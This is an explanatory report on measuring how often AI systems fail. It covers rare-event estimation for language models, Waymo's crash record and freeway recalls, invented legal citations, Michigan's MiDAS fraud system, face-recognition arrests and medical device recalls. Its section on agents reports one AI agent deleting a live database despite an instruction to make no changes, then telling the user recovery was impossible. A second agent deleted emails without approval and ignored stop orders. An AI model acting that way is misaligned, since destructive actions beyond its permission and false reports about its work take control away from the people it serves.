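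The researchers reversed the effect of the security training and kept going past the original model until failures were common. In one batch of 1,024 attempts, 124 failed. They used the probabilities of those failures to calculate how quickly the rate would drop as they restored the training, then extrapolated back to the model they wanted to assess. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct testing. The method could estimate rates as low as about one in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 checked answers, while direct testing can require hundreds of thousands of answers. But it needs detailed output from the model before and after the extra training, which a hospital buying a commercial chatbot is unlikely to get.

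Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare event using only a model's answers, by splitting the event into a series of more common ones. If one answer in ten is unusually long, one in ten of those is longer still, and so on for five steps, the longest answers have a probability of one in 100,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long answers. The prompts come from an artificial process that makes models easy to compare, and the researchers warn that the results do not estimate how often the problem occurs in use.

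Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied a similar method inside small models to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. At such low rates, some earlier methods often found no failures and estimated zero, while another tended to overestimate. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead monitored answers as the model wrote them and devoted more of the testing to those that seemed to be heading towards a failure.

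A developer also has to predict failures on questions that nobody has asked yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test question was to produce a bad answer and fitted a trend to the ten riskiest. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. They assumed that the later questions came from the same source as the test questions, and did not study what happens when users change what they ask.

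All these methods need a definition of failure and a way to recognise it. A simple program could detect the insecure code in Reichherzer and colleagues' main example, but recognising a wrong diagnosis may take a specialist.

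## Driverless cars: failure rates measured on the road

Driverless taxis have now covered enough miles for researchers to measure some of their failure rates directly. In the United States, companies must report crashes involving automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and researchers can get crash rates for human drivers in the same areas from police records. Few other uses of AI have such a good human baseline. Calculating a crash rate also takes a count of miles driven, which no national rule requires operators to publish. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes its mileage voluntarily, so nearly all the useful evidence is about its cars.

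### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone (841 fewer) and 95% fewer that killed or seriously injured someone (55 fewer). The figures include crashes regardless of who caused them, and count injuries to pedestrians as well as passengers.

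Dividing the difference, 841 crashes, by the percentage reduction gives the number expected at the human rate. Waymo's more exact figure for the reduction in injury crashes is 82.12%, so the expected number is 841/0.8212, or about 1,024. Subtracting 841 leaves about 183 for Waymo.

| | Any injury | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|
| Expected at the human rate | 1,024 | 58 |
| Waymo's crashes | 183 | 3 |
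| Reduction | 82% | 95% |
| Plausible range for the reduction | 79% to 85% | 85% to 99% |

These 95% ranges assume that crashes are independent and that the benchmark is exactly right. The range for serious crashes is wide because Waymo had only three. A fleet that averaged 8.8 serious crashes over this distance would still have three or fewer about one time in 40. Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from about a ninetieth to about a seventh of the human rate, and even a seventh would be a large improvement. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison of deaths because it has not driven enough miles for one.

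The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, against 169 expected. Rear-end crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and cautious driving can only partly prevent a car from being hit from behind.

### An outside count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, published its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (plausible range 60% to 75%).

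The researchers' main difficulty was that companies had to report even trivial incidents to NHTSA, such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park, which people rarely report to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. From 977 incidents between July 2021 and December 2024, they excluded those that were not crashes, did not happen on a public road or happened while a person was driving. They judged 159 of the remaining 736 to be reportable or possibly reportable. Driverless Waymo cars accounted for 64 of these, over about 50 million miles.

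The IIHS figure of 68% includes crashes that only damaged property, while Waymo's 82% is for crashes that injured someone. When Teoh and colleagues looked only at injury crashes, their result was almost the same as Waymo's.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's analysis, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| IIHS study, 2021 to 2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |

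Waymo's estimates of injury crash rates are about two and a half times as high as the institute's, for both Waymo's cars and human drivers. Waymo counts any crash in which someone alleges an injury, while Teoh and colleagues generally left out cases where a person complained of pain but then left the scene. For human drivers, Waymo also adds an estimate of crashes not reported to the police and gives more weight to the busy streets where its taxis work. Because these choices raise both rates by a similar factor, they hardly change the estimated percentage reduction in injury crashes.

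The institute's count involved a good deal of judgement. Its researchers included every doubtful case, which probably made Waymo look worse. But the severity of injury was unknown in seven of Waymo's 64 crashes, and the 81% figure excludes them. Counting those seven and the equivalent human crashes as injury crashes lowers the reduction to about 75%.

The study is also not fully independent of Waymo. It relied on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash descriptions written by the companies, and Teoh and Kidd have worked with Waymo researchers to write guidelines for such comparisons. But Waymo would break federal rules by leaving an injury crash out of its reports, and other people involved in the crash would often know about it. Hidden crashes are therefore unlikely to explain a difference this large.

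No reliable crash rate exists for any driverless operator other than Waymo. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable driverless crashes by Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless service in October 2023, but they had no mileage figures from which to calculate a rate. They judged Cruise's car to be the main cause, or possibly the main cause, in 22% of its crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. That difference could be due to chance, and even a real difference would not show which company crashed more often per mile. Waymo's record is not evidence that another company's cars are safe.

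### How fair is the human benchmark?

Comparing a driverless fleet's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes can make people look almost twice as safe as they are. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo's rate counts its own vehicles that crash, so the human rate must count crashed vehicles too. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles would therefore have a lower rate than human drivers, but would look worse if compared with the 1.9 figure. Both Waymo and the institute used crashed vehicles for the human rate.

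Unreported crashes are harder to account for. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human count to compensate. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 700 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74%. Some adjustment is reasonable, but the national estimate may not be right for the cities where Waymo operates. Waymo does not adjust the count of serious crashes, which are less likely to go unreported.

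The choice of roads matters even more, as the rates for individual cities show.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

Waymo's cars crash slightly more often in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but their reduction in crashes relative to human drivers is larger in San Francisco because the human benchmark there is more than three times as high. Waymo calculates this benchmark by weighting each part of a city by how much its taxis drive there. This is sensible because dense districts have more crashes, but it gives San Francisco a large influence on the overall result. The city accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles and more than half of the crashes expected at the human rate. Teoh and colleagues based their San Francisco benchmark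 on a much wider area that includes Oakland, and found that Waymo's cars had only 35% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers.

Reversing both choices still leaves a large reduction. Leaving out San Francisco gives a reduction of 73%, and also dropping the adjustment for unreported crashes gives about 60%.

Waymo does not adjust for the time of day, which probably makes its safety record look worse. People crash more often late at night, and 41% of the Waymo crashes in the institute's study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. This suggests that Waymo's taxis do more of their driving at night, although nobody has published the mileage needed to confirm it.

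The human benchmark also includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. It is the right benchmark for predicting what happens if driverless taxis replace ordinary traffic, but a careful, sober driver deciding whether to take a Waymo needs a stricter one. Nobody can calculate that yet, because records of miles driven do not separate sober drivers from drunk ones. The age of the cars seems to matter less. In a 25-million-mile study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving cars from 2018 to 2021.

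Driverless cars also injure fewer people partly because they are often empty. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the institute's reportable crashes had nobody inside, and 81% of those crashes injured no one, compared with 55% when the car was occupied. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated are also down 82%. This is a good answer for the crash rate per mile, but passengers may care more about the rate per trip. If a taxi drove one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, it would have 1.34 injury crashes per million passenger miles, which is twice the published rate but still 64% below the human benchmark.

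Waymo also keeps changing its software. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warns that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven with older versions. Waymo's earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles found 79% fewer injury crashes, according to Claims Journal (2026). Nearly four-fifths of Waymo's miles have come since then, and the total reduction is now 82%, so later versions seem to have done about as well on average, although that average could hide a bad version.

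Reimer also points out that people help the cars remotely. Waymo's staff can send a car information when it encounters something unusual. The crash rate therefore measures the cars and staff together, much as a trial of AI in breast cancer screening measures the software and radiologists together. A company that copied the software without the support staff could not expect the same crash rate.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

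Waymo's benchmark for human drivers covers only surface streets, not freeways. The company began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025 and says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Its record on city streets is weaker evidence of how its cars perform on freeways, where traffic is faster and a closed lane may be marked only by signs and cones. In 2026, its cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes.

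The first series of incidents began in April, when Waymo's cars in the Phoenix area passed signs warning of closed ramps and entered construction zones, once on April 11 and five times on April 19 (The Washington Times, 2026). On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo stopped its freeway rides and issued a recall, which for a driverless car usually means a software update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two faults that could occur separately or together. The car could fail to recognise the construction zone, or it could give too much priority to avoiding other hazards, which better recognition of cones would not fix.

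Waymo began updating the software in June and gradually restored freeway rides from late July. The cars then entered more closed lanes. The later recall documents list eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo said none caused a collision or an injury.

*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, by Potter, describes two events in early November that drew the attention of California's Department of Motor Vehicles. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, highway patrol cars were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco when a Waymo car tried to pass them. It briefly drove onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

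On November 11, the department barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the operation an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public on November 17. Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its second nationwide pause of the year. It kept testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel, and its service on city streets, which provides more than half a million rides a week, continued.

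Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19. One was for the closed freeway lanes, where the company had no lasting fix yet and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. The other was for intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for it on November 6.

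News reports give different numbers for these events, mainly because they mix up the recalls. According to Rivers's account of the documents, the November recalls each appear to cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars. The figure of 3,871 comes from the June recall, as NHTSA (2026) confirmed in a letter to the company, and applies only to the fifth generation of Waymo's system. Similarly, the three cars in the California order were part of one event, while the recall documents list 11 incidents since the start of October.

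### What a crash rate can miss

Waymo argues that its crash rate could be this low only if its cars can handle many of the difficult situations that people handle. This is convincing for common situations, and for rare ones where a mistake usually causes a crash. It is much less convincing for closed lanes, because a car can drive into one by mistake and out again without hitting anything, so the mistake doesn't affect the crash rate.

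Even if every entry into a closed lane had caused an injury crash, Waymo's injury-crash rate might not have changed much. The spring and autumn lists contain 24 such entries, and adding them to the 183 injury crashes above would give 207, still 80% fewer than the 1,024 expected of human drivers. But if each had caused a serious injury, Waymo's serious-injury crashes would have risen from 3 to 27, and the reduction would have fallen from 95% to 53%. A car that drives at speed into a lane where people are working could easily cause a serious injury, so the department had good reason to act before anyone got hurt.

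The evidence on closed lanes is much poorer than the evidence on crashes. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of closed lanes the cars encountered, which Waymo has not published. Nobody has published a comparable rate for human drivers, some of whom also end up in construction zones. Most people would probably do better, since cones and a line of police cars are meant to be easy to understand, but no published rates confirm this.

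The timing of the incidents also suggests a shared cause. Waymo's cars run much the same software, and 12 of the 13 entries in the spring happened on two days. Human drivers who made the same number of errors would probably spread them over more places and days, so road workers would have less reason to fear any particular approaching car.

Shared software should make a mistake easier to correct because one update can reach every car, but the November incidents show that an update may not be enough. Waymo has had similar trouble with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars could stop for a bus and then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall's software update had worked, since most of the known violations had happened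 after Waymo installed it.

California will lift its freeway ban when Waymo shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has not said how reliable they must be. By the rule of three, showing that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 closed lanes would take about 3,000 encounters with closed lanes without a mistake. Those encounters would have to involve the same version of the software and a realistic variety of closures. Millions of miles on open road would add almost nothing to that total.

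## Incident reports, recalls and court records

For most uses of AI, nobody publishes usage figures comparable to Waymo's mileage. When a chatbot invents a court case or an agent deletes a company's data, the public learns of it from a ruling, a recall notice or a news story. A good record proves that such a failure can happen, and often shows how it happened and how much harm it did. It can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody records the uses that went well and many failures go unreported. The leaked slides about Watson's unsafe advice had the same limitation.

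The number of cases on record depends on more than the failure rate:

recorded cases = uses × failure rate × share of failures that someone records

Two thousand records could come from a system that fails once in 1,000 uses, if it was used 20 million times and people recorded a tenth of its failures. They could also come from a system that fails once in 50 uses, which is 20 times as often, if it was used 200,000 times and people recorded half of its failures.

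### Invented citations in court

In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. The lawyers had used ChatGPT for research, and their filing cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up.

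Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who teaches legal data analysis, lists *Mata* in his database *AI Hallucination Cases*. He generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI, so the database leaves out inventions that nobody noticed. It held 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). American cases dominate partly because American court records are easier to search. A British list with a looser rule includes suspected inventions as well as confirmed ones, and reached its hundredth case in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

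The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first weeks of the fourth. He mainly credits better AI models and tools, and told Robert that "I don’t think there are that many cases, all things considered". The latest figures will probably rise as he finds more rulings, but the fall from the first quarter to the third is harder to explain by rulings he hasn't yet found. Lawyers may also have become more careful, or judges may have stopped writing about every invented case.

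Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give a reason to doubt that better models are the whole explanation. They had eight successive versions of free ChatGPT draft the same 92 legal documents, then looked up more than 8,000 citations. GPT-3.5 invented or mismatched about 25% of its citations, compared with 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If errors were independent, a filing with ten citations would have a 12% chance of containing a bad one at the GPT-4o rate and a 49% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. The experiment ended with models from late 2025, however, so Charlotin may be right about the tools lawyers have used since.

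Invented cases are also the easiest errors to catch, because anyone with a legal database can look them up. Demir notes in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) that someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support in 933 of the 2,203 matters Charlotin had listed by October. A clerk has to read the decision to find that kind of error. If models now invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the number of matters added to Charlotin's list could fall faster than the number of errors in filings.

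Courts have responded with harsher penalties and new rules. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI, and its State Bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed requiring whoever signs a filing to vouch for its citations and quotations.

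These rules will not reach everyone who makes the mistake. Many of those people have no lawyer and no subscription to a legal database to check citations. But professionals make it too. In the autumn of 2026, a senior British prosecutor cited a non-existent case to the High Court. The Guardian, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), understood that the citation came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. The cases Charlotin has documented also include some judges' own orders.

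### Testing the tools that lawyers buy

AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that most people who filed invented material had used chatbots. This doesn't show that specialised legal tools are safer, because far more people may use chatbots. To compare them, researchers have to ask both the same questions and count the right and wrong answers.

In the spring of 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested AI legal research tools with 202 questions, which they had published in advance so that they could not pick questions to suit the result (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024). The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database and then gives the documents it finds to a language model. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if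 it was wrong or falsely claimed that a source supported it.

| Share of answers (%) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | 45 |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often, but Ask Practical Law AI left most questions without a complete answer, and nearly half of its complete answers were wrong. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4, without access to a legal database, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. Searching a database therefore helped, but much less than the advertising implied.

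These figures are out of date because the vendors have since replaced the products, as beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions, but it also describes a 2026 appeal in which the court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's newer tool, CoCounsel. Even in 2024, the rates did not measure how often a typical lawyer got a wrong answer, because the questions included difficult types, such as ones with a false premise.

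In a later test of commercial products, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, gave 210 research questions to three legal tools, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the lawyers were 71% accurate and the AI systems 79% to 81%. Lawyers still did better on about a third of the question types, especially those that required reconciling conflicting authorities. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, which sell the tools in the table above, did not take part, so the test does not show whether their products have improved.

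Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems built by researchers, using questions on European data protection law and a national civil code. The share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim ranged from 8% to 48%. On data protection, one system based on GPT-5 got only 1.5% of its claims wrong, but because its answers averaged 18 claims each, 20% of the answers contained an error. The rates are approximate at best, because the paper's stricter count, which should include only some of these errors, is sometimes higher than the full count.

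Demir looked at one likely cause of bad citations. He gave ten models excerpts from court opinions and asked them to choose which of several holdings the court was citing. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the correct answer. Six chatbot-style models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. The most cautious model, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, picked a wrong holding in 30% of them, but it also rejected the right holding in 26% of the questions that had one. All ten models were inexpensive, and the strongest models of 2026 might do better. The test resembles real legal research more closely than an ordinary exam does, because the authority a lawyer hopes to find often doesn't exist.

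### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to detect people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. MiDAS followed rules people had written and did not learn from examples. For almost two years, it could accuse a person of fraud, decide the case and start collecting the penalty without any employee looking at the file.

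MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers' records. Employers often reported pay for a whole quarter, and the software could spread it evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. If the software spreads her pay evenly, it records about $460 for each of the 13 weeks, so she appears to have hidden earnings while on benefits.

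The software then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped checking after finding work. Anyone who did not reply within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed its findings, and Robert Charette reported the results in IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018). Of 22,427 findings the software made alone, 93% were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 findings in which employees had some part.

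The difference suggests that human review prevented many false accusations, but it doesn't measure how many, because the agency did not assign cases at random. Employees may have reviewed cases where fraud was easier to prove. The 44% also shows that involving a person is not enough. An employee who sees only the software's averaged earnings cannot discover that the averaging is the problem.

The 93% is the share of fraud findings that were wrong, not the share of claimants whom the system falsely accused. The two can be very different when fraud is rare. If 1,000 of a million claimants commit fraud, a detector that catches them all but also flags 1.3% of the honest claimants would accuse about 13,000 honest people along with the 1,000 dishonest ones. About 93% of its accusations would be false, yet a vendor could truthfully advertise that it judges almost 99% of honest claimants correctly.

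The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused. MiDAS had no training data and its errors came from rules that somebody chose, so the case is not evidence of how often a learned system misjudges people. A lawyer could find the fault by reading those rules, but the same fault would be much harder to locate in a neural network. The agency's procedure would have magnified the errors of any software, because it treated silence as guilt and let an accusation take effect before anyone had checked it.

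### Wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Face-recognition software had matched a blurry security-camera image from the shop to an old driving licence photo of him. The report on the match was labelled as a lead only, not grounds for arrest. Detectives then showed six photographs to a security contractor who had seen only a recording of the theft, and she picked out Williams. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

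Three years later, the same police force arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after another false match. She was eight months pregnant, and the victim had not described a pregnant woman. By January 2025, the Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face-recognition matches. It found that police could probably have cleared most of the suspects before arresting them by doing basic work, such as checking an alibi.

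In 2018, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, tested facial recognition programs on a collection of 26.6 million photographs. The best program failed to find the right person in only 0.2% of searches. In June 2020, Detroit's police chief, James Craig, told a public meeting that facial recognition software by itself would fail to solve a case 95% to 97% of the time. His figure was a rough estimate, but it is so far from 0.2% that the difference needs an explanation.

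Part of it is distribution shift. The laboratory's figure comes mainly from clear, front-facing photographs like those that police take after an arrest, while a shop's camera may record a man in a cap from above. The 0.2% also applies only to searches for people whose photographs are in the collection. If the thief is not there, the program cannot find him, and the number of innocent people it finds instead is on average

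false matches = photographs searched × chance that two different people match

If each photograph has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, searching ten million photographs for a thief who is not among them returns about ten innocent people. Police can set a stricter threshold, but many searches return the closest faces, however poor the likeness. A language model makes a similar error when it picks the nearest legal holding because the right one is missing. A larger collection makes the problem worse in one respect, because it contains more people who happen to resemble the thief, and the resemblance will mislead a witness too.

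The laboratory also found in 2019 that many programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Black and Asian faces as for white ones, although the most accurate programs showed much smaller differences. Most of the people in the known wrongful arrests are Black. This fits the test results, but it could also reflect whose photographs police hold and whom they investigate.

A rate can't be calculated from these eight arrests because police departments don't publish how many searches they run or how many arrests follow. The count may also miss cases in which an innocent person pleaded guilty. In 2024, Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit by agreeing, among other things, that its officers would no longer arrest people based on a face-recognition match alone.

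### Recalls of AI medical devices

Recalls give a better denominator, since regulators publish a list of the devices they have authorised. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues searched for recalls of 950 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by late 2024. They found 182 recalls, involving 60 of the devices (6.3%).

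Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused the most recalls (109), followed by loss or delay of a function (44). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's authorisation. Devices without reported clinical testing were more likely to be recalled, which fits the researchers' suggestion that testing on patients would find some faults before sale. Many AI devices reach the American market without such testing because manufacturers can often get authorisation by showing that a device is similar to an earlier one.

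The 6.3% is the share of devices that were recalled, and it doesn't measure how often they gave wrong results. Some recalls concern faults in a scanner or its cables that have nothing to do with AI. The figure is also likely to grow, since devices authorised in 2024 had been on sale for only a few months. A low number of recalls may also reflect poor monitoring, because a company that monitors its product closely will find more faults to report than one that doesn't. Waymo's recalls similarly depend on somebody noticing that a car has entered a closed lane.

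### Two agents that deleted data

In July 2025, Replit's AI coding agent deleted the live database of an application that the software investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, but he restored it himself.

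The agent was able to delete live data, and the only safeguard was a written instruction not to. That finding is more useful than the agent's statement that it had "panicked", which news stories emphasised. The statement is poor evidence of the cause, since a language model produces an explanation of its conduct in the same way as any other text. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate agents' development databases from live ones.

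A case from February 2026 shows more clearly how a test can mislead. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval. This worked for weeks on a small practice inbox. Her real inbox was far larger, and the agent ran out of room for its working text and condensed it. By her account, the instruction to wait was lost in the process. The agent began deleting messages and, though she sent orders to stop from her phone, continued until she reached the computer it was running on.

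The practice inbox was too small to trigger this fault, so no number of clean runs on it could have revealed the problem. Yue published screenshots of the exchange, so the sequence of events is well documented, but the explanation of the cause is her own interpretation. The two incidents can't be used to estimate how often agents delete data they should keep. Both became news partly because one involved a well-known investor and the other a specialist in keeping AI under control.

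### Wrong outputs and missing checks

In each of these cases a system produced something wrong, and then nothing stopped it from taking effect.

| Case | Wrong output | Check that was missing or failed |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Court decisions that did not exist | Lawyers relied on ChatGPT for copies |
| Michigan | Findings of fraud based on averaged pay | No employee read the file |
| Robert Williams | Match to the wrong man | The witness had not seen the theft |
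| Replit | Command to delete a live database | The agent needed nobody's approval |
| OpenClaw | Deletion of messages without approval | Orders to stop had no effect |

The causes in the middle column have little in common. ChatGPT had no source for the decisions it cited, MiDAS correctly applied a bad rule, and OpenClaw lost an instruction. No single improvement to AI models would have prevented them all, and a better model would not have helped in Michigan. The failures in the right-hand column are more alike, because the check was either absent or based on the same faulty information as the output. The security contractor in Detroit compared Williams with the same image the software had mismatched, so her choice added almost no evidence for the match.

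Some checks fail even when the checker knows the risk. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee at a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. After learning that quotations in his filing did not exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. Automation bias may explain why he trusted the first draft, but the correction looks more like an attempt to avoid reading the decisions.

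Software can do some of this checking. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into extracts from real briefs and had an agent based on GPT-5 look for them. It found 84% of the bad citations, but its overall score implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct. It was good at finding cases that did not exist and worst at finding wrong page numbers. A clerk who uses such a tool would catch many more errors than one who checks nothing, but would also have to look up many sound citations.

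Vendors can share the blame when lawyers don't check a tool's citations, though. A lawyer who must read every decision that a tool cites saves less time than the vendor promised, and a tool that is wrong often enough saves none. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) describes a lawyer who told a court that he had relied on Lexis+ AI's "explicit assurance of citation accuracy". He still had a duty to check, and the court fined him $3,500, but the vendor had told its customers that they hardly needed to check.

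### How incidents reach a database

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects cases from every field. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a similar monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news. Both depend on journalists, so they over-represent failures that are new, dramatic or easy to explain, and those in countries with an active press. The tenth chatbot to give a particular kind of bad advice is less likely to make the news than the first, even if it harms more people.

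Official schemes instead depend on a legal duty to report. Manufacturers of medical devices must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and American operators of driverless cars must report crashes. These schemes catch routine incidents as well as dramatic ones, but somebody still has to connect the harm to the device. If both the software and the doctor miss a tumour, the patient may learn of the cancer a year later without anyone suspecting the software. The FDA warns that its reports cannot establish how often a problem occurs.

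Errors are easier to notice in some fields than in others, which also distorts comparisons between fields. Courts have produced thousands of records of AI errors because the opposing side in a lawsuit has a strong reason to check citations, and judges explain their decisions publicly. When a chatbot gives a patient bad advice at home, there is no opposing side to check it and no judge to issue a public ruling. A longer list of failures in law than in medicine therefore doesn't mean that AI is less reliable in law.

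Researchers can sometimes estimate how many incidents a database misses by comparing it with another. If the first holds 200 incidents, the second holds 100, and 40 appear in both, then the first contains 40% of the second's incidents. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 200/0.4, or 500. This calculation assumes that an incident in the first database is no more or less likely than any other to be in the second. Two databases that draw on the same newspapers break that assumption, because they include the same famous cases and miss the same obscure ones. The true total would then be higher than 500. The estimate also can't account for incidents that nobody noticed, since they could not enter either database.

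## How engineers and regulators judge whether a system is safe enough

Even with good test results and incident records, someone still has to decide whether a system is safe enough to use. To do this, engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry usually list what could go wrong, rate how bad and how likely each event is, set a target, design safeguards, gather evidence, use it to argue that the system meets the target, and monitor the system in use.

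### A triage assistant, step by step

Suppose a group of clinics wants to put an AI assistant on its website. Patients would describe their symptoms, and the assistant would tell them to call an ambulance, see a doctor or stay at home. The numbers in this example are invented.

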